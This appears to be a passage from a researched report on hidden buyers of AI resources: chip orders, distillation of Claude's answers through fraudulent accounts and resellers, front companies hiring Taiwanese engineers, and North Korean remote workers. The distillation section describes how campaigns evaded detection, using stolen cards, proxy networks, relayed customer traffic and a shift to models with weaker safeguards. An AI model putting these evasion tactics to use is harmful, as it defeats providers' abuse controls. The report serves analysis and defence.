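A hidden buyer would now have more reason to lie about where the designer comes from. In its guidance, TSMC tells staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including when orders come from intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. A front with a competent design team and no visible Chinese owner could still pass many of these checks.

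## Model outputs collected through false accounts and resellers

In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused a growing number of Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers through thousands of false accounts to train their own models. A company that sells access to an AI model delivers answers within seconds, and the customer can keep a copy of each one. TSMC had more time to ask who would use the dies that Sophgo ordered, because they took months to make.

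### What a weaker model can learn from a stronger one

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model and saves the answers. The developer then adjusts a weaker "student" model until it assigns a high probability to each piece of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the pieces before it. Developers call this second step supervised fine-tuning.

A chatbot can learn from questions paired with good answers, but an AI agent works through a task in many steps, so it needs examples of the steps as well. If a programmer asks Claude to fix a software fault, Claude might search the files, change a line, run a test, read the error message and try something else. The transcript records what Claude could see at each point and what it did next. A student model trained on thousands of these transcripts can learn what to do when a test fails. Programmers publish plenty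 of finished code, but it would not teach this, and they rarely record every command and failed attempt.

The reasoning Claude produces on the way to an answer is especially valuable for training a student model, which is partly why Anthropic now summarises it. A strong model can also write the tasks and mark the attempts for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

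Much distillation is ordinary practice. Leading developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and researchers in China have openly described distilling American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found the practice had spread from academic experiments into industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used a second OpenAI model to translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan taught a smaller model to plan how several agents should work together, using plans produced by another OpenAI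 model.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, so a developer's contract with the seller largely determines what it may do with a model's answers. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict this unless Anthropic gives permission. Anthropic also does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese AI company that wants to train on Claude's answers therefore has to hide both its identity and its purpose.

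### Sixteen million exchanges

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and the model's reply.

| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
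| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

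DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths. Anthropic does not say how many of the 24,000 accounts each company used, except that Moonshot used hundreds. The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, which a programmer who uses Claude heavily might reach through legitimate work.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is good evidence of central control, because thousands of unconnected customers would not have switched together so quickly.

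### The resellers in between

The companies mostly reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access to American models in places where the developers do not offer it. These services open accounts under false identities and use stolen payment cards and login credentials. They spread their customers' requests over many accounts, some with Anthropic and others with cloud companies that offer Claude.

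An account reseller does much the same job as a front company in the chip trade. A front company usually needs a bank account, an address and enough credibility to place a large order, but a false account needs much less, and the reseller can replace it when the developer closes it. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

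Those other customers may only have wanted a good chatbot they could not buy at home. Like the smaller customers of the MKS sales staff in Shanghai, they helped keep a route open to more worrying buyers.

### What made the pattern visible

Each request could look ordinary on its own. Anthropic's example is a prompt any business might send, telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

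DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns. Some of their prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. An ordinary user may occasionally want this, but a developer collecting training data needs thousands of examples. Other prompts asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, which few people outside China would have an obvious use for.

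Unlike the sellers in the chip cases, Anthropic had the payment data, the timing and the full text of many requests in one place. It could also compare network addresses and, in some cases, ask other companies whether they had seen the same users. It could see less when traffic came through a cloud company or another intermediary that removed user information.

Shared payment cards are strong evidence that one group controlled several accounts, but that group could be a reseller with many customers. Metadata that leads to a named researcher is much better evidence of who the customer was. MiniMax's product plans are weaker evidence by themselves, since many AI companies were working on coding agents at the time. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, but it has not published the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

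### Customers' conversations as training data

By September, Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest was Alibaba's. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company gives these figures:

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
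| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total is about nine times that of the three February campaigns combined. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had earlier attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The periods overlap, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice. Subtracting the earlier figure from the total leaves at least 122 million exchanges after 5 June, unless Anthropic later found traffic that it had missed. That would be more than 2 million a day, which fits the reported peak of nearly 3 million.

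The totals are only a rough guide to how much each company learned, because an agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task and some of the traffic served other purposes. Alibaba, for example, also used Claude to help develop its own training systems.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek meanwhile obtained more varied prompts by forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude. They allegedly passed off Claude's replies as their own models' output and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account sent fewer than six requests per day on average, and customers had written them for their own purposes. The traffic would therefore have contained few of the repetitive prompts that had exposed the earlier campaigns,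 which makes evidence about the accounts themselves more important.

Xiaomi allegedly saved its customers' conversations with its own model and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Most of the replaying began as a free trial was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to attract useful conversations. The timing is suggestive, but AI companies often run free trials to win customers.

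In these cases the companies concealed what they were doing from their own users as well as from Anthropic. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, tried to have Moonshot's model analyse surveillance footage of a particular person and unknowingly sent the material to an American company instead. Anthropic could describe this because a model's provider receives the data that customers submit with their requests.

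### Buying transcripts second-hand

A company can also get Claude's answers without prompting Claude itself. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them, often without the customers' knowledge. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, allegedly bought such transcripts from data vendors. Anthropic could trace the original conversations to the people who wrote the prompts, and perhaps to the reseller, but not to SenseTime. But according to Anthropic, SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, which is probably how Anthropic learned about the purchases.

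MiniMax allegedly went further and set up its own proxy service through a company that does not disclose the connection. The company was closer to a front than to a shell company, as Anthropic calls it, because it sold a real service to outside customers. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax created it to collect conversations. This is fairly weak evidence, because customers in China can buy Chinese models directly and would mainly need a reseller for American ones. The hidden ownership is stronger evidence, though Anthropic does not explain how it discovered it.

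### How this differs from smuggling chips

Closing an account stops further collection, but the buyer keeps the answers it has already saved and can still copy them, whereas the buyers of the Nvidia equipment in the New Jersey warehouse lost it when agents removed it. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so attributing all of an account's exchanges to one company would produce errors.

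A model's developer has a record of exactly what the buyer took, even though no goods cross a border for customs or inspectors to check. If it has kept the requests, it can look back through months of them and work out which abilities someone was trying to copy. Lenovo, by contrast, could not track its baseboards after they left its distribution centre.

The buyer also has to keep coming back. A server works for years, but answers from an old model are less useful once a better one is available, as MiniMax's switch suggests. Each return gives the seller another chance to detect the buyer. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not last as developers get better at detecting and limiting distillation.

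Anthropic now requires some suspicious customers to verify their identity, similar to the know-your-customer checks that chip sellers make. It also blocks requests that look like distillation. Such measures can lead buyers to turn to other models. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking-related skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, then gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model because their safeguards were weaker. Sellers can notice more by comparing what they see, as with Iran's gauges, and Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with competitors, cloud companies and the authorities.

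### Accusations from OpenAI, Google and the US government

Other companies had complained before Anthropic did. In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. In early 2026 OpenAI accused Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation. Google's threat researchers said similar attempts against its Gemini models had become more frequent over the previous year.

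In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Anthropic's September account includes all of these companies except StepFun, as well as Xiaomi and SenseTime.

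The overlap makes the accusations more credible, but the sources are not fully independent. The American developers hold most of the usage records, and Anthropic had already been sharing its findings with the authorities. The agencies may have their own intelligence, which would explain why they were willing to comment on what the Chinese government knew.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. This could spoil a training set, but it is hard to do fairly. The article points out that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and have no way to know. A visible identity check gives an honest customer a chance to correct the mistake.

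### The replies, and the accusers' interests

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba also did not immediately respond to a request about Anthropic's September figures. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'* reports that the embassy had already called the White House's April accusations "pure slander".

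Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to an American official. They made no specific commitments. They are right that distillation is standard, but their defence does not address the use of false identities and stolen cards, which would be fraudulent whatever the buyer did with the answers.

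The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with the companies it names and has long supported export controls on chips. In February it argued that rapid Chinese progress had been wrongly taken as a sign that those controls were ineffective, when the progress depended in significant part on American models. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, described the accusations as part of a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

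This is a good reason to discount Anthropic's judgements about how much the copying mattered, but a weaker reason to doubt that it took place. Anthropic gave specific numbers and dates, several other organisations reported similar activity, and the disclosures are somewhat embarrassing for Anthropic, whose checks let through thousands of false accounts. Still, a defendant in the chip cases can challenge the evidence before a judge, while a company named in a blog post or an advisory has no comparable opportunity.

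### How much distillation explains

American officials attribute most of China's progress to distillation. The three agencies describe it as the core of the companies' strategy, and one official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depended on abilities extracted from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

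The second view seems more plausible for a model as a whole. Distillation works best on a student that is already capable, and building one takes computing power and skilled engineers. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek has said its V4 model trails the best models by about three to six months. Copying rivals would produce such a lag, but so would developing a model independently with fewer chips.

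For skills such as using tools and writing code, distillation may explain much more. Anthropic says its research found significant gains in these areas from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. The companies' behaviour is better evidence, because MiniMax would have had little reason to redirect half its traffic within a day, or Alibaba to send millions of requests daily, if the answers had been only slightly useful.

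Distillation can also help a company get more out of scarce chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it was appealing because a team could save the answer to one expensive query and train on it many times. The company still needs chips to train the student model, whether it owns the machines or rents them abroad.

### Who gave the orders

Usage records can identify who sent a request more easily than who approved it. A small team acting on its own could have made the 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges reported in February. Alibaba's operators, at their peak, made that many in little more than an hour. Traffic on that scale costs a lot and feeds into a company's main products, so it is hard to believe that no senior manager knew. The evidence of senior involvement is stronger for Moonshot, because the metadata matched senior staff.

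The evidence of a government role is much weaker. The three agencies said only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that Beijing directed them. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

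## Engineers and data workers who did not know their employer

A company that trains on a stronger model's answers still needs engineers to build its own model. If it can't buy the best chips, it may also need engineers to design chips. Taiwan has many chip designers, and Chinese companies have hired them through fronts that hid the real employer from the Taiwanese government and sometimes from the engineers.

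Such cases are unusually well documented in Taiwan because running an unapproved Chinese business there is an offence in itself. Under the Cross-Strait Act, which governs relations with mainland China, a mainland company needs permission to do business in Taiwan, and Taipei Times (2021) notes that this includes headhunting. Mainland chip design companies are unlikely to get permission because Taiwan prohibits mainland companies from investing in chip design, according to the Taiwan High Court's *刑事判決 114年度上易字第899號*, a criminal judgment of February 2026.

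### Bitmain's two companies

In 2017 Bitmain, Sophgo's sister company, set up two subsidiaries in Taiwan, WiseCore Technology and IC Link, to develop AI chips and hid their mainland funding, according to Apple Daily's *Taiwan arrests 4 from Beijing-based Bitmain for poaching semiconductor engineers* (2021).

Prosecutors said the plan began with a new company in China chaired by a Taiwanese engineer. He recruited colleagues from his former employer in Taiwan, and they formed a headhunting team to staff a research centre there. The team offered to double salaries and advertised openly on Taiwanese job sites. Local media reported that IC Link hired 200 engineers in 2018 from companies such as MediaTek, at NT$7 million to NT$11 million a year (about $250,000 to $390,000).

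Bitmain does not seem to have tried very hard to hide from the industry, since it used public advertisements and its recruiters were often the engineers' old colleagues. It mainly needed to deceive the ministry that approves investments. Many of the engineers may have known or guessed who was paying them.

In March 2021 investigators searched both companies and questioned 19 people. Five months later, prosecutors deferred prosecution of four suspects and fined them NT$300,000 (about $10,700) each, Taipei Times reported. The prosecutors did not have enough evidence that anyone had stolen trade secrets. Each fine was about 4 percent of the lowest reported annual salary for an engineer. Paying 200 engineers that salary would cost NT$1.4 billion a year, more than a thousand times the four fines combined.

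### Samoan, Japanese and Cayman covers

In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it suspected the Chinese chipmaker SMIC of recruiting engineers through a Taiwanese subsidiary that posed as a Samoan company, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*. SMIC did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Taiwan probes Chinese chipmaker SMIC for allegedly poaching staff* (2025). An accusation by investigators is weaker evidence than a court judgment.

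A Samoan company is useful because it looks like an ordinary foreign investor. A senior prosecutor in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, told the technology news site Rest of World that the method is to register as another country's company and put a non-Chinese person's name on the filing. *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026) summarizes reporter Kinling Lo's investigation for the site.

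Shenzhen Gongjin Electronics, a maker of networking equipment, allegedly applied openly at first. Taiwan rejected its application over alleged ties to the Chinese military, and the company came back through a foreign investment structure. Chen, Tsai and Madjar report in *MAC to stiffen rules on talent poaching* that five people accepted more than NT$558 million (about $20 million) from Gongjin to set up TWin Advanced Technology in Hsinchu. The registered contact was a Japanese national. The rejection might have prompted officials to watch for a second attempt, but to spot it they would have had to connect the Japanese contact with Gongjin.

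A front can also take over staff who already work for the hidden employer. Prosecutors accuse Naura, a Chinese maker of chip manufacturing equipment, of using a Taiwanese citizen to run a front company from 2019. By 2023, Naura had moved 26 engineers there from its Taiwan office and was paying for them with what it called "agency fees", according to Taipei Times (2025). Yunhe Zhiwang, a Shanghai company that develops networking chips for data centres, reportedly hid behind a Singaporean firm and hired former Intel and Microsoft employees (TrendForce, April 2025).

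A front company can acquire engineers faster by buying an existing team than by recruiting one. In January 2015 a Cayman Islands company called Availink bought the set-top box business of Sunplus, a Taiwanese chip designer, for NT$330 million. Prosecutors said Availink was acting for a Beijing chip company under the same control. The Hsinchu District Court's *刑事判決 113年度易字第659號* records the prosecutors' view that a former Sunplus general manager with a role in the new company did not know of the plan. If he did not know, the engineers who came with the business probably did not know that they now worked for the Beijing company either.

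### An American company with colleagues in Nanjing

The clearest employee account comes from a 32-year-old chip designer who joined Blue Ocean Smart System's Hsinchu office in spring 2020 to work on an AI chip, believing the company was American. It paid him $120,000, about twice the industry average. He gradually noticed that he had never spoken to an American colleague. The people in his weekly meetings, who received his code and designs, were all in Nanjing.

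Investigators raided the office in August 2021 and shut it down, alleging that it was a front for a Nanjing company whose Chinese name differed by one character. According to Edwards, the engineer had stayed because he liked the work. He had noticed the most important clue, but nothing in the account suggests that he reported his employer.

An engineer in this position also has to worry about legal trouble. Vincent Huang, a lawyer who has represented more than a dozen people summoned for questioning in such cases, said some found it hard to prove that they had no way to check who was funding their employer. An employee who suspects something may therefore prefer to leave quietly. The Blue Ocean engineer later turned down another small chip company because he could find little information about it.

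Hui He, who leads research on China's semiconductor industry at the consultancy Omdia, objects to treating this hiring as espionage. She says the Chinese companies were following market principles, and that Western and Taiwanese firms also hire people in China. She has a point about the engineers, who were free to accept a better salary. Her argument is less persuasive as a defence of the companies, since a firm with an ordinary commercial reason to hire would not normally need to present itself as Samoan. But Taiwan bans Chinese chip design, so even a harmless company has no lawful way to open such an office.

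### What Taiwan's investigators have found

The bureau has announced four large sweeps since March 2025.

| Announced | Companies | Places searched | People questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 11 | 34 | 90 |
| August 2025 | 16 | 70 | 120 |
| March 2026 | 11 | 49 | 90 |
| August 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 |

BSS's *Taiwan probes 17 China-funded firms over high-tech talent poaching* (2026) reports that the latest sweep took more than 300 investigators, who said the companies had tried to conceal their Chinese backers. Only some of the companies design chips. One makes batteries, another carbon fibre composites, and Taipei Times lists the phone charger brand Anker among those under investigation in March 2026. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much AI talent China has hired this way.

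Over six years the bureau completed 166 investigations of technology companies suspected of hiding Chinese ties, or about 28 a year. An investigator gave reporters a similar figure of 25 to 30 a year in August 2025, according to Taipei Times. Rest of World found court records for 36 of the cases, all of which ended in convictions, and 33 of those involved research or chip design. Taiwanese cases become public only when a court gives judgment, so 36 out of 166 is not a conviction rate.

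Prosecutors usually charge the companies' managers with operating without permission, which is much easier to prove than theft. The Hsinchu office prosecutes roughly 70 percent of its cases of illegal Chinese operations but only about 20 percent of its trade secret cases. Chinese ownership can still be hard to prove. The Hsinchu court acquitted a defendant in the Availink case in March 2025, but the High Court reversed the decision eleven months later and sentenced him to eight months in prison.

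Front companies created much of the evidence against them by employing people. In March 2026 a Hsinchu court fined an optoelectronics company NT$2 million (about $62,000) for working illegally for a mainland business. The Hsinchu District Court's *刑事判決 114年度易字第964號* lists emails, WeChat messages, staff business cards, employment contracts, health insurance records and data on employees' income in foreign currency. A front can keep its parent's name off the company register, but it still has to pay and insure its staff, and someone has to direct their work. In another case, some senior recruits could start only after offices in China had approved them, according to Tsai and Chung in *Four convicted over tech-talent poaching for China*.

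Most of the sentences are light. The New Taipei District Court's April 2026 ruling, *刑事簡易判決 115年度審簡字第68號*, gave two defendants suspended terms of five and six months and ordered them to pay NT$280,000 and NT$300,000. But Taiwan has raised the maximum penalties. *Investing In... 2026* (Mao, Yu and Tien, 2026) explains that amendments passed in June 2022 target Taiwanese people who lend their names to mainland investors. A separate crime of economic espionage carries up to 12 years in prison, but prosecutors have to show that someone took a protected technology.

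Hui He thinks poaching has slowed in the past three to five years, partly because of these rules and partly because China now trains more of its own chip designers. The number of raids has fallen since 2021, when the bureau searched 100 companies. This is consistent with her view, but it could also be because the bureau cut back after assigning all 2,000 of its investigators to the campaign in 2020.

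### Data workers and anonymous clients

AI developers pay many people to write examples, compare a chatbot's answers and correct its mistakes. These workers often do not know which developer will use their work.

The developer hires a data vendor, such as the American company Scale AI. The vendor turns the request into written instructions and gives the project a code name. It recruits workers through a subsidiary or a website with a different brand, and in some countries through a local outsourcing firm. A worker accepts confidentiality terms, passes a test and starts the tasks, which may arrive one at a time with no mention of the client.

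Scale recruited workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines through a subsidiary called Remotasks. It later used another platform, Outlier, to find people with degrees or specialist skills. In *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023), an investigation for The Verge and New York magazine, Josh Dzieza found that the Scale and Remotasks websites did not mention each other. Projects had names like "Pillbox Bratwurst". The companies warned workers not to discuss their jobs, but most workers knew too little to reveal much. Dzieza also found three recruitment sites that appeared to belong to Surge AI, one of Scale's main competitors. Surge's chief executive would neither confirm nor deny that the company owned them.

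More recent work involves practice environments that developers use to train AI agents by reinforcement learning. An environment might be a copy of an online shop or an office program, with a task for the agent and a way of scoring the result. Software engineers build the copies, while lawyers, doctors or bankers may write the tasks and marking criteria. Mercor, a Californian company, specialises in recruiting such professionals. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Mercor and Surge, which had both worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, were moving into environments. Citing unnamed sources, it also reported that Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, was working with Anthropic.

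This secrecy is usually lawful. A developer's instructions reveal what its model does badly and what it hopes to sell next, so it has good reason to keep them from competitors. After Meta agreed to buy 49 percent of Scale in June 2025, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to take its work elsewhere.

A code name differs from a front company because it hides the client only from the workers, not from the vendor. Remotasks workers knew much less about the client than Scale, the vendor, did. Bitmain's recruits, by contrast, may have known more about their employer than the Taiwanese government did. To hide its identity from everyone, a developer would have to deceive the vendor too, or find one willing to help.

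There appears to be no public case of a developer buying human-made training data through a front after being barred from buying it. The closest is Anthropic's allegation that SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude's conversations from data vendors, but a model wrote the valuable part of those transcripts. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that such purchases do not happen, because nobody inspects data vendors' client lists.

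Workers can also unknowingly contribute to projects they might have refused. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had used workers on Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing platform, to label images for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. The workers did not know the images were for a military project. Google was a legitimate contractor and seems to have broken no law, but a buyer with a forbidden purpose could divide up its work in the same way.

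### How the clients' names got out

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale had left thousands of pages of project documents in 85 Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. They covered work for Google, Meta and xAI, and clients had marked some of them confidential. Scale had made the documents easy to share because it needed to instruct a large and changing workforce. In response, Scale disabled public sharing.

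Contractors told Business Insider that they could often identify the client despite the code names, sometimes by asking the chatbot they were testing what it was. A developer can train a model not to reveal its name, but a worker who also uses the public version may recognise its style.

A month later, the same outlet found a spreadsheet that Surge had left open to the public, listing the websites that workers could and could not use on a project for Anthropic. Anthropic said it had not known about the list. Even when a client is careful with its own files, its confidentiality can therefore depend on how careful its vendor and the vendor's subcontractors are.

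The companies exposed by these leaks all risked little more than embarrassment and rivals learning about their work. A buyer that was breaking the law would probably give its vendor vaguer instructions. But vague instructions tend to produce poor data, particularly for complicated agent tasks, where workers need to know what counts as success.

### North Korean workers with American names

North Korean IT workers reverse the arrangement by hiding their identities from their employers. International sanctions bar North Korea from much ordinary trade, so it sends IT workers abroad, or has them work from home, to earn foreign currency under false names and backgrounds.

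The worker applies for a remote job using a real American's stolen identity. If the company makes an offer, it mails a laptop to an address in the United States. An accomplice there keeps the laptop switched on and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the new programmer appears to be logging in to the employer's network from an American home. The accomplice receives the salary, takes a share and sends on the rest.

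Christina Chapman ran one of these "laptop farms" at her home in Arizona. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a federal judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. According to the Department of Justice, the scheme used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. That is about $55,000 per company, less than many programmers earn in a year, which suggests that many of the jobs were short or part-time. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home. She had mailed another 49 abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

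Each employer saw one new employee with valid-looking papers and one delivery address. A courier firm had no particular reason to look for a pattern, but it could have noticed that dozens of companies were sending laptops to the same house, much as a bank could have linked Li Fangwei's companies by their shared addresses.

Some of these workers gain access to sensitive technology as well as wages. In charges announced in June 2025, prosecutors alleged that a worker in another scheme had obtained export-controlled files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. They said American accomplices had set up shell companies to make the workers look like employees of genuine businesses.

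KnowBe4, a company that trains office staff to recognise hackers, hired a North Korean for its internal AI team in 2024 after he passed a background check and four video interviews. The company caught him because his new laptop began loading malware as soon as he received it. A worker who quietly did his job might have lasted much longer. A meeting in person would have been harder to pass than the checks the company used.

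### Why staff are difficult to keep quiet

Skilled people recognise what they are making. Chip designers, for example, can tell roughly what a chip is for from its layout. Khan's network could divide the work of making a centrifuge among its workshops because each part had exact dimensions. Research is harder to divide because the people doing it have to discuss what failed and decide what to try next.

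Employees also talk to each other. Google tried to limit knowledge of Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, to a few hundred of its 88,000 employees. Work began in spring 2017, and The Intercept revealed the project in August 2018, using internal documents and people familiar with the plans as sources. Thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven earlier that year, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Google's staff could complain with relatively little fear of arrest, so a developer in a more repressive country might keep a project secret for longer.

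Recruitment makes more people aware of a front. Companies notice when it doubles salaries to hire their staff, and people who turn down its offers know about it too. In 2018, the year of IC Link's reported hiring spree, the president of the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya said that Chinese competitors typically lured away a manager, who then recruited former colleagues. Investigators did not raid Bitmain's companies until 2021.

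That delay is a reason not to rely too heavily on staff to expose these operations. John Chen, a director of the Taiwanese chip design company MicroIP, told Rest of World that almost everyone in the industry knew or had heard of people whom Chinese companies had approached or employed. Yet prosecutors say a software operation linked to the phone maker OnePlus had been running in Taiwan since 2014 and had recruited more than 70 engineers. The public learned of an arrest warrant for OnePlus's founder, Pete Lau, only in November 2025. Lau did not respond to requests for comment.

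The engineers risked losing good salaries and perhaps faced some legal risk themselves, and Veerman's experience after he reported Khan would discourage others from coming forward. A data worker usually has less to lose from one project, but also knows less and may have no contact at the client to ask. Both groups can fear confidentiality terms more than they need to. American law, for example, protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected crime, whatever the contract says.

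## What the cases share, how they were exposed and how much is missed

Frits Veerman is the only employee known by name to have reported one of these networks to the authorities, and Khan still got away. The tips about AI servers in Singapore and New Jersey may also have come from employees, but the informants remain anonymous. The table compares the main cases. Layers are the companies and brokers between the hidden buyer and the legitimate seller. The years run from the first known purchase to the first known official action or public report. An asterisk marks a case that rests at least partly on unproven allegations.

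| Item bought | Hidden buyer | Layers | Insider at the seller | Scale | Years until exposure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges (Khan) | Libya | At least 2 | Yes | 10,000 ordered | 6 | Intelligence |
| Pressure gauges (MKS) | Kalaye Electric, Iran | 5 | Yes | 1,185 | 3 | Probably intelligence |
| AI chip dies (Sophgo)* | Huawei | 1 | None known | 2 to 3 million | Up to 4 | A laboratory teardown |
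| GPUs (Hao Global) | Firms in Shenzhen and Hong Kong | 1 or 2 | None known | About $50 million | Under 1 | A stopped shipment, then a tip |
| GPUs (Janford)* | Unnamed, China | At least 2 | Yes, allegedly | 400 A100s | 1 | Not public |
| GPUs (ALX)* | Unnamed, China | At least 2 | None known | 200 to 1,600 H100s | Up to 3 | Probably export records and a site check |
| Servers (Earthmade)* | Unnamed, China | At least 2 | None known | Over $300 million | About 3 | Not public |
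| Servers (Company-1)* | Several firms in China | 2 | Yes, allegedly | $2.5 billion ordered | 1 to 2 | Not public |
| Servers (Megaspeed)* | Unknown, if any | 1 | None established | Up to 50,000 GPUs | About 1 | Commerce Department monitoring |
| Servers (Aperia)* | Unknown | At least 2 | None known | About 10,000 H100s | About 1 | An anonymous tip |
| Claude's answers* | Alibaba and others | Usually 1 | None known | 151 million exchanges for Alibaba | Under 1 | Anthropic's usage records |
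| Chip engineers in Taiwan | Bitmain | 1 | Not applicable | About 200 | 3 to 4 | Not public |

### Third countries and cover businesses

Almost all the networks that moved goods sent them through a third country. Khan's used Dubai and Cheng used Hong Kong, while the chip smugglers mostly used Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Sophgo is the main exception, since it ordered from TSMC openly as a Chinese company. Chinese traders can also act as intermediaries for buyers in other countries. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong.

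The largest orders generally came from companies with an obvious use for the goods, such as a cloud company or a chip designer. Janford, supposedly a property company, allegedly got only 400 ageing A100s to China. The case against Li Ming is an exception. It involves about 5,600 H100s, though Li allegedly claimed to work for a firm called Luxuriate Your Life.

A broker can also build a cover for a single order. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a case that the news site The Information uncovered. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an email address, and rented data centre space to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff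 came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks later.

Epoch AI notes that the order was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit by Nvidia. The purpose of the visit was to check that the equipment was properly installed, and it probably was installed properly for a few weeks.

### A few large buyers and many small ones

CNAS models chip smuggling as two separate routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, a real cloud company acts as a front, buying in bulk from server makers and diverting part of what it buys.

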